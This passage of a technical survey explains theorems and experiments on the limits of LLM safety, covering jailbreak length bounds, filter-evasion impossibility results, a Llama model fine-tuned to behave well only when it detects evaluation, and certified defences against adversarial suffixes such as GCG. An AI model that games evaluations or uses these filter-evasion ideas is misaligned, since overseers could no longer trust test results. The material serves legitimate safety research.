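- The harmful component behaves badly after every possible prompt. Its average score is never above $\gamma$, which is a negative number.
- The two components stay distinguishable. On text that the harmful component writes, the KL divergence between their next sentences averages more than $\beta$, however long the text already is.

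Under these conditions, for any $\epsilon > 0$ there is a prompt after which the whole model's next sentence has an average score below $\gamma + \epsilon$. The prompt needs at most

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha} + \ln\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \ln 4\right)$$

sentences. With $\alpha$ at one in a million and $\epsilon = 0.1$, this is $17.5/\beta$. The last two terms cover the distance from even odds to near-certainty that the harmful component is writing.

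The proof only has to show that one successful prompt exists. If the logarithm of $P_-(s)/P_+(s)$ averages more than $n\beta$ over the texts that the harmful component generates, then it exceeds $n\beta$ for at least one of those texts.

The result concerns an average score, so its strength depends on the size of $\gamma$. If every sentence scores either −1 or +1, then $\gamma = -0.2$ means the model writes a harmful sentence about 60% of the time after the attack. The theorem covers only the next sentence, so an answer that begins with a harmful sentence and then turns into a refusal still counts as a success for the attacker.

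Wolf and colleagues extend the result to three common defences:

- A system prompt with safety instructions lengthens the attack roughly in proportion to its own length.
- In a conversation, each refusal becomes part of the text and counts as evidence for the well-behaved component, so the user has to supply enough harmful text to outweigh the model's replies.
- Choosing the best of $N$ answers adds $\ln N/\beta$ sentences to the attack. With 10,000 answers to choose from and $\beta = 1$, that is about nine sentences.

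### When the harmful weight is zero

The theorem doesn't apply when $\alpha$ is zero, which Wolf and colleagues describe as removing a behaviour altogether instead of making it rarer. Softmax gives every harmful answer a positive probability, but this doesn't rule out an $\alpha$ of zero for a real model, because $\alpha$ is not the probability of a harmful answer.

A model could write a harmful sentence with probability 1 in 1,000 at every step, regardless of the prompt or the text so far. If it contained a component with weight $\alpha$ of one in a million that always wrote harmful sentences, the whole model would write three in a row with probability at least one in a million. The actual probability is one in a billion. Longer runs of harmful sentences rule out smaller values of $\alpha$ in the same way. This model therefore has no harmful component of the kind the theorem requires, even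 though it regularly writes harmful sentences.

Real models do respond to context, so this example is unrealistic. Training might still produce something in between, such as a model that tends to go back to refusing however harmful the preceding text is. The paper's abstract extends the result to any behaviour that has a finite probability, but only "within the limits of this framework". Anyone applying the theorem to a particular chatbot therefore has to show that the chatbot is such a mixture, and nobody can extract the components from a real model to check.

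Limits on prompt length also weaken the conclusion. If a service accepts at most 100 sentences and $\beta = 1$, the theorem no longer guarantees that an attack can succeed once $\alpha$ is below about $4 \times 10^{-44}$. But $\alpha$ can be that small without affecting how the model handles ordinary requests. If $\beta$ is 0.01, the guarantee is already lost at an $\alpha$ of one in three, because the term $\ln 4/\beta$ alone comes to 139 sentences. An attack within the 100-sentence limit could still work in either case, because the theorem gives only an upper limit on the length needed.

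Finally, a prompt can exist and still be hard to find. The proof draws prompts from the harmful component, which an attacker can't isolate. Wolf and colleagues partly answer this objection with another theorem. If the likelihood ratio doesn't vary too much from text to text, most sufficiently long texts from the harmful component succeed. The attacker then needs only a reasonable imitation of that component, and Wolf and colleagues tested whether such an imitation works.

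### The tests on Llama 2

In their tests, Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Meta's 13-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model to behave badly on agreeableness, a trait from a public dataset, and used the copy to stand in for the harmful component. They estimated $\beta$ at about 20 for this pair of models, which would make each sentence hundreds of millions of times more likely under the harmful copy.

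The researchers then gave the original chat model longer and longer prompts written by the harmful copy. From the first few sentences, they estimated that the model would switch to harmful behaviour after about three sentences. Its behaviour did get worse after roughly that many, although some answers still steered away from the harmful style while others fully adopted it. The default system prompt delayed the change by about one sentence. A model that had not gone through alignment also switched.

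These results support the general mechanism, but the estimates are rough. The experiments used the original chat model as a stand-in for the well-behaved component when measuring $\beta$, but for the whole mixture when testing the prediction. The traits tested, agreeableness and opposition to immigration, also differ greatly from weapons instructions, which developers train models much harder to withhold.

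For the model without alignment training, $\beta$ was about five times smaller than for the chat model. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that RLHF may make harmful text rarer but also easier to distinguish from other text. If this holds, training could make a model easier to attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training cuts $\alpha$ from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million and raises $\beta$ from 4 to 20. The prompt length for even odds then falls from 1.1 sentences to 0.7, so the trained model is slightly easier to attack even though its harmful text is rarer.

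Later evidence fits the framework only loosely. In Wang and colleagues' tests of whole conversations, models answered questions that they had refused when each was asked alone. The framework could explain this if the surrounding questions act as evidence for a harmful component. But the mixture doesn't obviously predict the same effect from unrelated questions, and the tests didn't measure $\alpha$ or $\beta$.

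### "Mission Impossible"

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, reach a similar conclusion without a mixture of components. They divide each prompt into a concept, such as how to build a bomb, and a query, which is the wording around it. The attacker may change the query but not the concept. The theorem rests on three assumptions:

- The concept alone determines which answers are possible, and the query only changes their probabilities.
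- After alignment, the model still gives meaningful answers, and the harmful ones it learned in its original training remain possible.
- The attacker can find queries that move the model's probabilities over answers by up to a distance $\epsilon$ towards harmful ones.

For a concept with $n$ possible answers, consider every way to divide the total probability among them. The harmful zone consists of the divisions that give harmful answers a combined probability of at least some threshold $p$. An attacker succeeds if the model is already in the harmful zone or within $\epsilon$ of it. The theorem puts the probability of success at no less than

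$$1 - \gamma_s\,\big(1 - \Phi(a_\epsilon)\big)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $1-\Phi(a_\epsilon)$ is a limit on how much of the space lies beyond the attacker's reach. $\gamma_s$ (unrelated to the $\gamma$ in the mixture theorem) measures how densely training concentrates models in the very safe region, compared with spreading them evenly over the whole space. The probability is taken over the models that training might produce.

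Suppose 6% of the space is beyond the attacker's reach. If training spread models evenly, the attacker would succeed with probability at least 94%. If training made that region up to ten times as dense, this lower bound would fall to 40%. At 17 times, the formula gives a negative number, so the bound no longer guarantees the attacker any chance of success.

The region the attacker cannot reach shrinks quickly as the number of possible answers, $n$, grows, because $a_\epsilon$ includes the term $\sqrt{n-1}\,\epsilon$. With 10,001 answers and $\epsilon = 0.05$, that term is 5. If the rest of $a_\epsilon$ is zero, only about 3 parts in 10 million of the space are out of reach, which makes the attack look almost certain to succeed.

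But density can rise even faster. In a space with 10,000 dimensions, squeezing the models into a region half as wide in every direction multiplies the density by $2^{10{,}000}$. Refusal training does something like this when it puts nearly all the probability on a few stock refusals. Su and colleagues state that their result holds if training has not concentrated models in an extremely safe area. They argue that training can't easily do so, because there are many more ways to write a harmful answer than people can match with safe examples. But a model can refuse with high probability using only a few different refusals.

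The theorem also depends heavily on the assumption that an attacker can move the model's answers by $\epsilon$. It gives how often a change of that size is enough, but it doesn't show that rewording a prompt can move a particular model's answers that far.

Unlike Wolf and colleagues' framework, this one treats whole answers instead of single sentences, and it doesn't need a component that stays harmful after every prompt. Both assume that a model can still give harmful answers after training. Su and colleagues attribute this to the KL penalty in RLHF, because the exact optimum under that penalty can still give any answer that the reference model could give. They propose changing the penalty for harmful prompts only, so that it compares the model's answers with the reference model's answers to a safer version of the prompt, such as one with an added instruction to follow ethical standards.

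They tested the change with DPO, on plain requests and ten kinds of attack. The average success rate fell from 42.0% to 37.0% on the HarmBench benchmark and from 28.4% to 20.9% on 100 prompts from AdvBench. The general helpfulness score fell from 6.8 to 6.6. The change makes harmful answers less likely but doesn't eliminate them, since the reference model can still give them after the added instruction.

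### Rice's theorem and arbitrary programs

Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Rice's theorem (1953) extends this to every non-trivial property of what programs compute, meaning any property that some programs have and others don't. "Never outputs bomb-making instructions" is such a property. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) points out that the theorem doesn't cover properties of the program's description, such as having at most 100 states. An algorithm can check those by reading the description.

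Harm is undecidable because an algorithm that could determine whether each program is safe could also determine whether each program stops, which Turing showed is impossible. Any program can be extended with a final step that prints bomb-making instructions once the original program stops. The extended program is safe exactly when the original never stops, so determining whether it is safe would also determine whether the original stops.

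*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives the example of a short program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. Nobody has proved it, though searches up to $4 \times 10^{18}$ have found no counterexample. To certify this program as safe, someone would have to prove the conjecture.

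The theorem is about an algorithm that has to work for arbitrary programs with no limit on their inputs or running time. But a deployed language model performs a limited number of operations for each token, and its prompts and answers have a maximum length. In principle, a developer could try every prompt and inspect every answer, so questions about the model's behaviour are decidable.

Checking every possible prompt would in principle answer questions such as whether a model with greedy decoding ever gives a harmful answer, or whether any prompt has a failure probability above one in a million, but there are far too many prompts to check. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ prompts of just ten tokens, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need about $3 \times 10^{30}$ years.

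### Systems built to stop

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) accepts that Rice's theorem applies to arbitrary AI systems and concludes that developers should restrict which systems they build. If they start from operations proved to have a property, and combine them only in ways that preserve it, every system they build has that property. For example, each layer of an ordinary neural network takes a fixed amount of computation, so a network with a fixed number of layers always finishes.

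An agent that calls a language model repeatedly until a task is done may never finish, even though each call does. Melo and colleagues propose limiting the total number of steps or building a mechanism into the model that forces it into a final state. This makes alignment decidable but, as they note, does not make the system aligned. An exhaustive check could also show that the system is harmful.

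It also does not make the check practical. They give $2^{80}$ steps as an example of a tractable limit, but a computer running a billion steps a second would take about 38 million years to complete them. They also suggest running the harm judge on every output and replacing any output it rejects with one it approves. The resulting system is safe by the judge's standard without an exhaustive search, but they acknowledge that defining the judge is then the hard part.

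Gumbau Mezquita objects that the finite case also has an undecidable problem. By Trakhtenbrot's theorem, no algorithm can list every statement that is true of all finite structures. So although a developer can decide whether one fixed, finite system is safe, no general method can certify a safety property for every finite system it might turn into. The objection is fair if an AI system can rewrite itself without limit. It is much weaker for a chatbot with fixed weights, because the developer needs a new certificate after each round of training but never has to certify all future versions at once.

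Complexity theory is probably a better guide to practical difficulty than undecidability. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) collects several recent results. For one simplified type of transformer (the design behind most language models), verifying even simple properties is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory required can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Verifying that a sufficiently expressive AI system meets a strict safety requirement is coNP-complete in some settings. Großmann stresses that these are worst-case results. A particular model with a convenient structure could be much easier to verify.

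### Filters weaker than the model

Developers often put a filter in front of a model to block harmful prompts, but a filter is only practical if it uses less computation than the model. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch et al., 2025) proves that this difference in computing power can make it impossible for the filter to detect some harmful prompts.

Their main theorem shows that, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a language model and a source of adversarial prompts that can make the model produce harmful answers. No filter that runs significantly faster than the model can distinguish these adversarial prompts from the innocent ones. If a filter this fast lets through 99% of the innocent prompts, it also lets through about 99% of the adversarial ones.

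The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, meaning problems that are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve, with no shortcut. Cryptographers have proposed building them from a calculation that they believe must be done one step at a time, but nobody has proved this. Most modern cryptography rests on similar unproved assumptions.

Ball and colleagues also prove two versions with weaker cryptographic assumptions. In these, an attacker can get past any filter that runs in polynomial time (its running time doesn't grow explosively with the length of the prompt), even if the filter is slower than the model, but both assume that the model cooperates with the attacker. Another version covers filters that rewrite prompts instead of rejecting them, if a sufficiently robust method of watermarking text exists.

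For filters that inspect answers, Ball and colleagues show that for every language model there is another, about as fast, whose harmful answers no efficient filter can tell apart from the first model's answers, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. They choose the definition of harm as well as the second model, and harm in this sense has to be hard to recognise from the text. They note that an output filter is trivial to build if it is easy to determine whether an answer is harmful. Explosives recipes are probably closer to this easy case than their example of a hard one, a business plan that quietly leads a company to exclude certain clients.

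All these theorems prove that some troublesome model exists, but not that any model in use is like it. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their main proof may behave in a contrived way, but they argue that contrived weaknesses have mattered in practice before. In 2016, someone stole more than $60 million through Ethereum, a cryptocurrency platform, by using a flaw that experts had regarded as a theoretical curiosity.

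That is a good reason to take the result seriously, but it doesn't justify the paper's broader conclusion that filters outside the model can't achieve safety. A filter might work well for one particular model even though no filter works for all of them. The theorem does mean that a developer can't prove a filter effective without using some fact about the model behind it, because a proof that treated the model as a black box would have to hold for every model, including one on which the filter fails.

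The main theorem also doesn't cover a filter with as much computing power as the model. Ball and colleagues reply that a developer with such a filter might as well use it in place of the model, and would then have to align the filter. This seems a little hasty, because a filter that only has to recognise harmful requests may be easier to make reliable than a chatbot that has to answer everything.

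### What finite tests cannot separate

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, asks whether any finite set of tests can establish that a model is aligned if the model may behave differently when tested. The theorem assumes that the tester observes only a finite set of possible exchanges and that the model can respond to signs that it is being tested. It also assumes that there are at least two possible models, one aligned and one not, that behave identically in every exchange the tester might observe but differently elsewhere.

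The two models therefore produce the same test results with the same probabilities, so no rule based on those results can tell them apart. Santos-Grueiro calls this "normative indistinguishability". The proof is short because the third assumption already contains most of the conclusion. He describes the result as conditional, not as a universal impossibility theorem.

He illustrates this with a simulated robot that has to cross a bridge over lava. The bridge has blue guardrails in all 1,000 test layouts, but only half the time once the robot is in use. A robot that always avoids the lava passes every test, and so does one that takes the safe route when it sees many guardrails and a risky shortcut when it doesn't. A robot that never learned to cross without guardrails would pass too, so the test results also can't be used to distinguish a careless robot from a strategic one.

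Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B to comply perfectly when a prompt contained explicit signs of an evaluation and to behave differently when the same purpose was only implied. This shows that ordinary fine-tuning can produce such a model, but it doesn't show that developers' models behave this way. Großmann cites some evidence of milder effects from a 2026 experiment by Deckenbach and colleagues, in which models refused harmful prompts on safety benchmarks more often after fine-tuning on texts that describe evaluation procedures.

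The same paper also contains a more encouraging result. Let $V$ be the total variation distance between a model's answers in testing and in use, and let $I$ be the information, in nats, that everything the model sees gives about whether it is being tested. If testing and use are equally likely beforehand, then

$$V \le \sqrt{2I}$$

A model that can't tell whether it is being tested or used has to behave the same in both settings. This limit is loose, like the earlier one on small updates to the weights. With $I = 0.02$, it allows the failure rate in use to be up to 20 percentage points higher than in the test.

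$I$ falls to zero when testers run a random sample of real requests through the deployed system with nothing to mark it as a test. Held-out tests already require this condition, so the theorem doesn't refute the statistical bounds on average failure. If two models often differ in use, they will also differ on a large enough random sample of that use. But testers can't infer from the sample how the model behaves on requests that almost never come up, which is where an attacker would look.

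### Finite rulebooks

Pérez-Acle considers an AI assistant that writes small programs and a gatekeeper that decides from each program's code whether it may run. The gatekeeper has two finite rulebooks, one for approving programs and one for rejecting them, and must base every decision on evidence that a machine can check in finite time. Pérez-Acle asks whether the two rulebooks together can sort every program correctly.

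The answer depends on the requirement.

| Requirement | Can evidence confirm every violation? | Can evidence confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Never let the published output depend on a secret | No | No |
| Eventually answer every input | No | No |

If a program takes a forbidden action, running it for enough steps will confirm this, but a run without one doesn't prove that the next step will be safe. For secrets, the gatekeeper would have to compare two outputs that may never end, and it can't tell an output that has ended from one that is slow. Pérez-Acle proves a general rule behind all three rows, that for requirements about visible behaviour, evidence can confirm exactly what a finite record of that behaviour can settle.

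He also shows how to construct a safe program that a given rulebook fails to approve. The program searches for evidence that the rulebook approves it, and performs the forbidden action if it finds any, so any rulebook that approved it would be approving an unsafe program. A rulebook that approves only safe programs therefore never approves this one, which searches forever, does nothing forbidden and is safe. The program is only slightly longer than the part of the rulebook that checks the evidence, so adding rules produces a new exception about as long as the expanded rulebook.

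If programs have a time limit, a checker can answer any question about a program's behaviour by running it until the limit. But no always-correct checker can be much faster than this on every program, because a program can run the checker on itself and then do the opposite of what the checker predicted. The checker can avoid this error only by taking so long that the program runs out of time. For machines with $m$ bits of memory, an always-correct checker may need on the order of $2^m$ steps.

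Such programs are rare unless someone writes them on purpose. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Among the longest programs, an eight-step test run missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones, but a 128-step run missed no unsafe programs of any length. Random programs are weak evidence about code that an AI agent would write, though these results suggest that the difficulty comes from adversaries rather than typical programs.

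The theorem applies when the submitted code can perform any computation and run without a time limit, when the requirement is about visible behaviour, and when every approval needs checkable evidence. A chatbot that only writes text up to a maximum length doesn't meet the first condition. An agent that writes and runs its own code may meet it, unless the developer limits the running time.

Even then, a gatekeeper can be useful if it doesn't have to approve every safe program. It needs a list it can check programs against, which includes every program it must allow and no unsafe ones. The verifier for eBPF, a system for adding small programs to the core of an operating system, works this way. It accepts only programs it can prove safe, so it rejects some safe ones. The equivalent for a chatbot is a system that sometimes refuses harmless requests because it can't establish that they are harmless.

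### The theorems compared

| Theorem | Main assumptions | What it excludes | What it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior Expectation Bounds (Wolf and colleagues) | The model is a mixture with a harmful component of weight $\alpha > 0$ that stays harmful and distinguishable; prompts can be long enough | A model that behaves well after every prompt | Models without such a component; short prompt limits; controls outside the model |
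| *Mission Impossible* (Su and colleagues) | Harmful answers survive training; rewording can shift the model's answers by $\epsilon$; training doesn't concentrate models in a very safe region | A high chance that the trained model resists the attacker | Models that training has moved far into the safe region; weaker attackers |
| Rice's theorem | Arbitrary programs with unbounded inputs and running time | One algorithm that judges the safety of every program | Proofs about particular programs; exhaustive checks of bounded systems, in principle |
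| Prompt filters (Ball and colleagues) | Time-lock puzzles exist; the filter is much faster than the model | A filter that works for every model and still lets innocent prompts through | Filters that suit a particular model; filters as powerful as the model |
| Output filters (Ball and colleagues) | Time-lock puzzles exist; harm is hard to recognise from the text | An efficient filter for every model and every definition of harm | Filters for harm that is easy to recognise |
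| Normative indistinguishability (Santos-Grueiro) | Tests cover a finite set of exchanges; an aligned and a misaligned model behave the same on all of them | Proof from those tests alone that a model is aligned everywhere | Bounds on average failure for requests like the tested ones; evidence from inside the model |
| Finite rulebooks (Pérez-Acle) | Programs have no time limit; approval needs checkable evidence of visible behaviour | A rulebook that approves every safe program and no unsafe one | Confirming forbidden actions; approving a restricted list; exact but slow checks within a time limit |

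## Certified defences against altered prompts

A model that refuses "Tell me how to build a bomb" may comply when the user adds a string of gibberish to the end. In 2023, Zou and colleagues published Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a program that searches for such strings. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) reports that strings of only 20 tokens worked on GPT-3.5 up to 84% of the time.

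Certified defences aim to prove that a system rejects every altered version of a harmful prompt within a stated distance of the original. The strongest proofs hold even for attacks that nobody has invented yet. But they all depend on a model or filter that has learned in training to recognise the original request.

### Erase-and-check

Kumar and colleagues' defence, erase-and-check, uses a filter that labels prompts as harmful or safe. To guard against added suffixes, it runs the filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on, up to $d$ erased tokens. If the filter labels any of these versions harmful, the system rejects the prompt.

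The guarantee takes two lines to prove:

1. If an attacker appends at most $d$ tokens to a harmful prompt $P$, one of the erased versions is exactly $P$.
2. If the filter flags $P$, the system therefore rejects the altered prompt.

The proof makes no assumption about how the attacker chose the tokens, so it covers gibberish, fluent sentences and attacks designed with full knowledge of the filter. It is also consistent with the theorem that no fast filter works for every model, because it assumes that the filter succeeds on $P$.

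The certificate therefore guarantees that, for any distribution of harmful prompts, the system catches altered versions at least as often as the filter catches the originals. This meant that Kumar and colleagues had to test the filter only on unaltered harmful prompts. The first filter they tried, Llama 2 with an instruction to answer "harmful" or "not harmful", flagged 92% of the 520 harmful prompts in AdvBench. The second was DistilBERT, a much smaller language model that they fine-tuned on 400 harmful and 400 safe prompts, plus shortened copies of the safe ones. It flagged all 120 harmful prompts in the test set.

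These certified detection rates are the same for any suffix length up to $d$. The 100% rate comes from a small sample, so by the zero-failure calculation, the filter could still miss up to 2.5% of harmful prompts from the same source, at 95% confidence.

Kumar and colleagues also attacked the DistilBERT filter without the erasing procedure, and 20-token GCG suffixes cut its detection rate from 100% to zero. Training had made the filter accurate on plain requests but gave it no protection against these suffixes, so the certificate for altered prompts comes entirely from the erasing.

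### The cost of checking more versions

An attacker may also insert a block of tokens in the middle of a prompt, or scatter single tokens through it. Erase-and-check can handle the first attack by erasing every possible block of up to $d$ tokens, and the second by erasing every possible set of up to $d$ tokens, but the number of checks grows quickly as the attacker can add more tokens or put them in more places. The last column of the table is for a 16-token request with 20 added tokens, so $n = 36$ and $d = 20$.

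| Where the attacker adds tokens | Versions to check | Checks in the example |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | $d + 1$ | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | at most $nd + 1$ | 531 |
| Scattered | $\sum_{i=0}^{d} \binom{n}{i}$ | about 55 billion |

At a millisecond per check, the scattered case would take about 21 months. In Kumar and colleagues' tests with DistilBERT, checking a prompt for a single block of up to 30 tokens took 0.3 seconds, while checking for just six scattered tokens took 28 seconds.

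More checks also give the filter more chances to flag a harmless prompt. If it wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless versions, independently, the system would reject 2% of harmless prompts after 21 checks and 41% after 531. Real versions of a prompt overlap, so the filter's errors on them aren't independent, but with Llama 2 as the filter, the system did reject noticeably more harmless prompts as the number of checks grew. The increase was smaller with DistilBERT, probably because Kumar and colleagues had also trained it on shortened versions of safe prompts.

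For suffixes of up to 20 tokens, the system correctly passed 97% of safe prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT. ChatGPT had written these prompts, and they were easy ones, such as a request to describe the life of Marie Curie. But if the filter flags "Tell me how to build a bomb", erase-and-check also has to reject "Tell me how to build a bomb shelter", because "shelter" is a short suffix. A better filter can't fix this, since the guarantee requires rejecting any harmful request with a short suffix added.

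Kumar and colleagues also built faster versions that check only some of the erased prompts. One of them caught more than 90% of GCG attacks with 30% of the checks, but it has no certificate because it may skip the erased prompt that matches the original harmful request.

### Randomized smoothing

Most other certified defences use randomized smoothing, which researchers developed for image classifiers. An attacker can sometimes make a classifier mistake a panda for a gibbon by changing every pixel slightly. To prevent this, the defender makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and takes the most common answer. A small change to the image barely changes the distribution of noisy copies, so it can't much change how often each answer comes up.

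Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter worked out the exact limit in 2019. If the noise is bell-shaped with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a share $p$ of the noisy copies gets the winning label, then no change of total size below $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ can alter the result. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. If the label wins 99% of the vote, the limit is about $2.3\sigma$. The proof uses only the classifier's votes, so the classifier can be any program.

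Text can't be adjusted slightly, the way a pixel can be made a little brighter, so a defender has to replace, delete or hide whole characters or tokens. Too many of these changes make the prompt unreadable. The distance between two prompts is the number of changed characters or tokens.

A majority vote is also harder to satisfy than the rule in erase-and-check, which rejects a prompt if the filter flags even one version. Kumar and colleagues show that a majority vote over the same erased versions could never certify a suffix longer than half of $d$. They can reject a prompt on a single flag because an attacker has little reason to make a safe prompt look harmful.

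### SmoothLLM

*SMOOTHLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to chatbots without retraining them. The system makes $N$ copies of the prompt, randomly changes a fixed percentage of the characters in each and has the model answer all of them. A judge labels each answer harmful or safe. If more than half are harmful, the system returns one of the harmful answers, and otherwise one of the safe ones.

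Let $\alpha$ be the probability that a single scrambled copy gets a safe answer. The system fails only if more than half of the copies get harmful answers, which has probability

$$\sum_{j > N/2}\binom{N}{j}(1-\alpha)^{j}\,\alpha^{N-j}$$

With $\alpha = 0.8$ and five copies, this is

$$10(0.2)^3(0.8)^2 + 5(0.2)^4(0.8) + (0.2)^5 \approx 0.058$$

so the vote cuts the failure probability from 20% to about 6%. With 11 copies it falls to 1.2%. But if $\alpha$ is below one half, voting makes things worse. With $\alpha = 0.4$, the chance of a safe result falls from 40% for one copy to 32% for five and 25% for 11.

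To calculate $\alpha$, Robey and colleagues assume that the attacker's suffix is "$k$-unstable", meaning that the attack fails exactly when at least $k$ of the suffix's characters change. Then $\alpha$ is the probability that at least $k$ of the system's random changes land in the suffix. For example, if the prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the suffix, and the system changes 24 at random, then $\alpha = 0.978$ for $k = 6$.

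The assumption had some support, since changing 10% of a GCG suffix's characters could cut its success rate to below 1%. But it concerns the attack rather than the model, so an attacker who knows about the defence can look for a suffix that survives scrambling. Erase-and-check makes no such assumption.

### The weaker assumption

*Towards Realistic Guarantees*, the November 2025 paper that allows some scrambled attacks to succeed, measured how quickly they fail. For GCG attacks on Llama 2 7B, the success rate after $i$ character changes was roughly

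$$0.292\,e^{-0.376i} + 0.013$$

The attack's success rate falls quickly at first and then levels off at 1.3%, which contradicts the original assumption that it reaches zero. After six changes it is 4.4%, so the paper sets $k = 6$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$. In the same 240-character example, $\alpha$ is now at least $0.95 \times 0.978 = 0.929$. The paper suggests ten copies for a defence that works at least 95% of the time. By the formula, two copies already give 99.5% (a tie counts as safe), and ten fail about 2 times in 100,000.

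That last figure is too optimistic to rely on. The 4.4% is an average over many suffixes, while the formula requires a limit for the specific suffix the attacker uses. Suppose that 5% of suffixes survive any amount of scrambling and the rest never do. The average success rate is then 5%, but the vote can't stop the suffixes that survive, however many copies the system makes. About 5% of attacks succeed instead of 2 in 100,000, and an attacker who finds one of those suffixes can use it every time.

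### Smoothing without an assumption about the attack

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, certify a safety detector against every attack that changes up to a given number of tokens. Let $g(x)$ be the probability that the detector flags a randomly altered copy of prompt $x$. They look for the lowest value that any attacker could achieve:

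$$\min_{x'}\; g(x') \quad \text{where } x' \text{ differs from } x \text{ in at most } d \text{ tokens}$$

If this minimum stays above a threshold, such as one half, the certificate covers every prompt within distance $d$.

There are too many altered prompts to try them all. Chen and colleagues instead consider the worst detector that would still flag the measured share, $g(x)$, of copies of the original prompt. They find it by choosing which copies it flags, so that the total probability of those copies is $g(x)$ for the original prompt and as low as possible for the altered one. This is a version of the knapsack problem, choosing the best combination of items that fits in a bag of limited size, and standard algorithms can solve it.

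When the noise consists of hiding tokens, the calculation is simple enough to do by hand. Suppose that a harmful prompt has 40 tokens, that each copy shows four of them at random, and that the detector flags 95% of the copies. An attacker then replaces three tokens. The chance that a copy shows none of the replaced tokens is

$$\rho = \binom{37}{4}\bigg/\binom{40}{4} \approx 0.723$$

Those copies are unchanged, so the detector classifies them as before. In the worst case, it flags none of the other 27.7%. It then still flags at least $95 - 27.7 = 67.3\%$ of all copies, which is a majority. This guaranteed minimum is 52.3% with five replaced tokens but falls to 45.7% with six, so the certified distance is five tokens.

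On AdvBench, Chen and colleagues certified a detector based on OpenAI's GPT-4o to an average distance of 2.02 tokens, using noise that replaces tokens at random. In a setting limited to suffixes, a detector based on Llama-3-8B reached an average of 6.41. Each certificate requires running the detector on many noisy copies of a single prompt to estimate the share it flags. Chen and colleagues also found that strong attacks got past nearly all the non-random defences they tested, so the small certified distances shouldn't be compared with the apparent success of defences that have no proof.

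A much larger distance might not be desirable. Chen and colleagues point out that 20 extra tokens can turn a harmful request into a safe one, for example by asking the model to refuse and explain the danger. Even one token can be too many, because "How do I kill a mosquito?" is one word away from a request for help with murder. A certificate that covers every one-word change to the murder request forces the system to refuse the mosquito question too.

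### Noise-augmented alignment

Smoothing can certify a useful distance only if the model gives the right answer to most of the damaged copies. If it gets only half of them right, the certified distance is zero. A person who sees four random words out of 40 may not be able to tell what the prompt asks for, and a model trained on complete sentences has the same difficulty.

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, use fine-tuning to raise that share. In each training example they hide a random selection of the user's tokens, varying the proportion between examples, and train the model to give the correct safety label or refusal from the remaining tokens. They hide tokens by preventing the model from attending to them, so the visible ones keep their original positions. The system prompt and the formatting around the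 user's message always stay visible.

The finished system hides tokens in many copies of each incoming prompt and takes a majority vote between refusing and complying. The attacker has full access to the model and may change up to $r$ of the user's tokens. Cheng and colleagues count substitutions, insertions and deletions as changes, but their proof compares two prompts of equal length position by position, so it covers only substitutions. As written, the proof doesn't apply to an added suffix, which makes the prompt longer.

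Fine-tuning raises $p$, the share of copies of a harmful prompt that the model refuses. The proof converts $p$ into a distance by the same argument as in the 40-token example, and it would hold for any model with that $p$, however the developer achieved it. To estimate $p$ for one prompt, Cheng and colleagues run the model on 100,000 copies and compute a Clopper–Pearson lower limit at 99.9% confidence.

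Cheng and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 100 kinds of harmful request, and fine-tuned the model on 80% of AdvBench's prompts. With 70% of tokens visible, the success rate of the GCG attack fell from 84.2% to 1.2%. The rate fell from 68.9% to 0.8% for TAP and from 72.1% to 1.5% for AutoDAN, which both write more natural-looking prompts than GCG. They report a median certified distance of eight tokens at this setting.

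The attack results may well be right, but the certified distances don't follow from the proof. The printed theorem requires the refusal share to exceed the compliance share by more than $1 - 2\rho$, where $\rho$ is again the chance that a copy shows none of the changed tokens. The proof ends with a stricter threshold, $2(1-\rho)$, which is correct. With 70% of tokens visible, a single changed token appears in 70% of copies. If a model refuses every copy of the original prompt but complies whenever it sees that token, refusal loses the vote 70 to 30. The printed condition would still certify this model. Cheng and colleagues describe a very similar model to argue that nobody can improve on their bound.

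Under the correct condition, $\rho$ must be above one half even if the model refuses every copy of the original. The third column of the table shows the largest distance this requirement allows for a prompt of any length.

| Tokens visible | Reported median distance | Largest distance the proof allows | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 | 6 | 34.2% |
| 20% | 24 | 3 | 48.6% |
| 30% | 21 | 1 | 56.1% |
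| 50% | 15 | 0 | 65.8% |
| 70% | 8 | 0 | 67.9% |

MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions with four options each, so guessing scores 25%. At 70%, which Cheng and colleagues recommend, the model keeps most of its ability but the proof certifies nothing. At 10%, the proof could certify up to six changed tokens, but the model does little better than guess. (Another table in the paper gives 94.1% as the MMLU accuracy at the 70% setting, with no explanation for the difference.)

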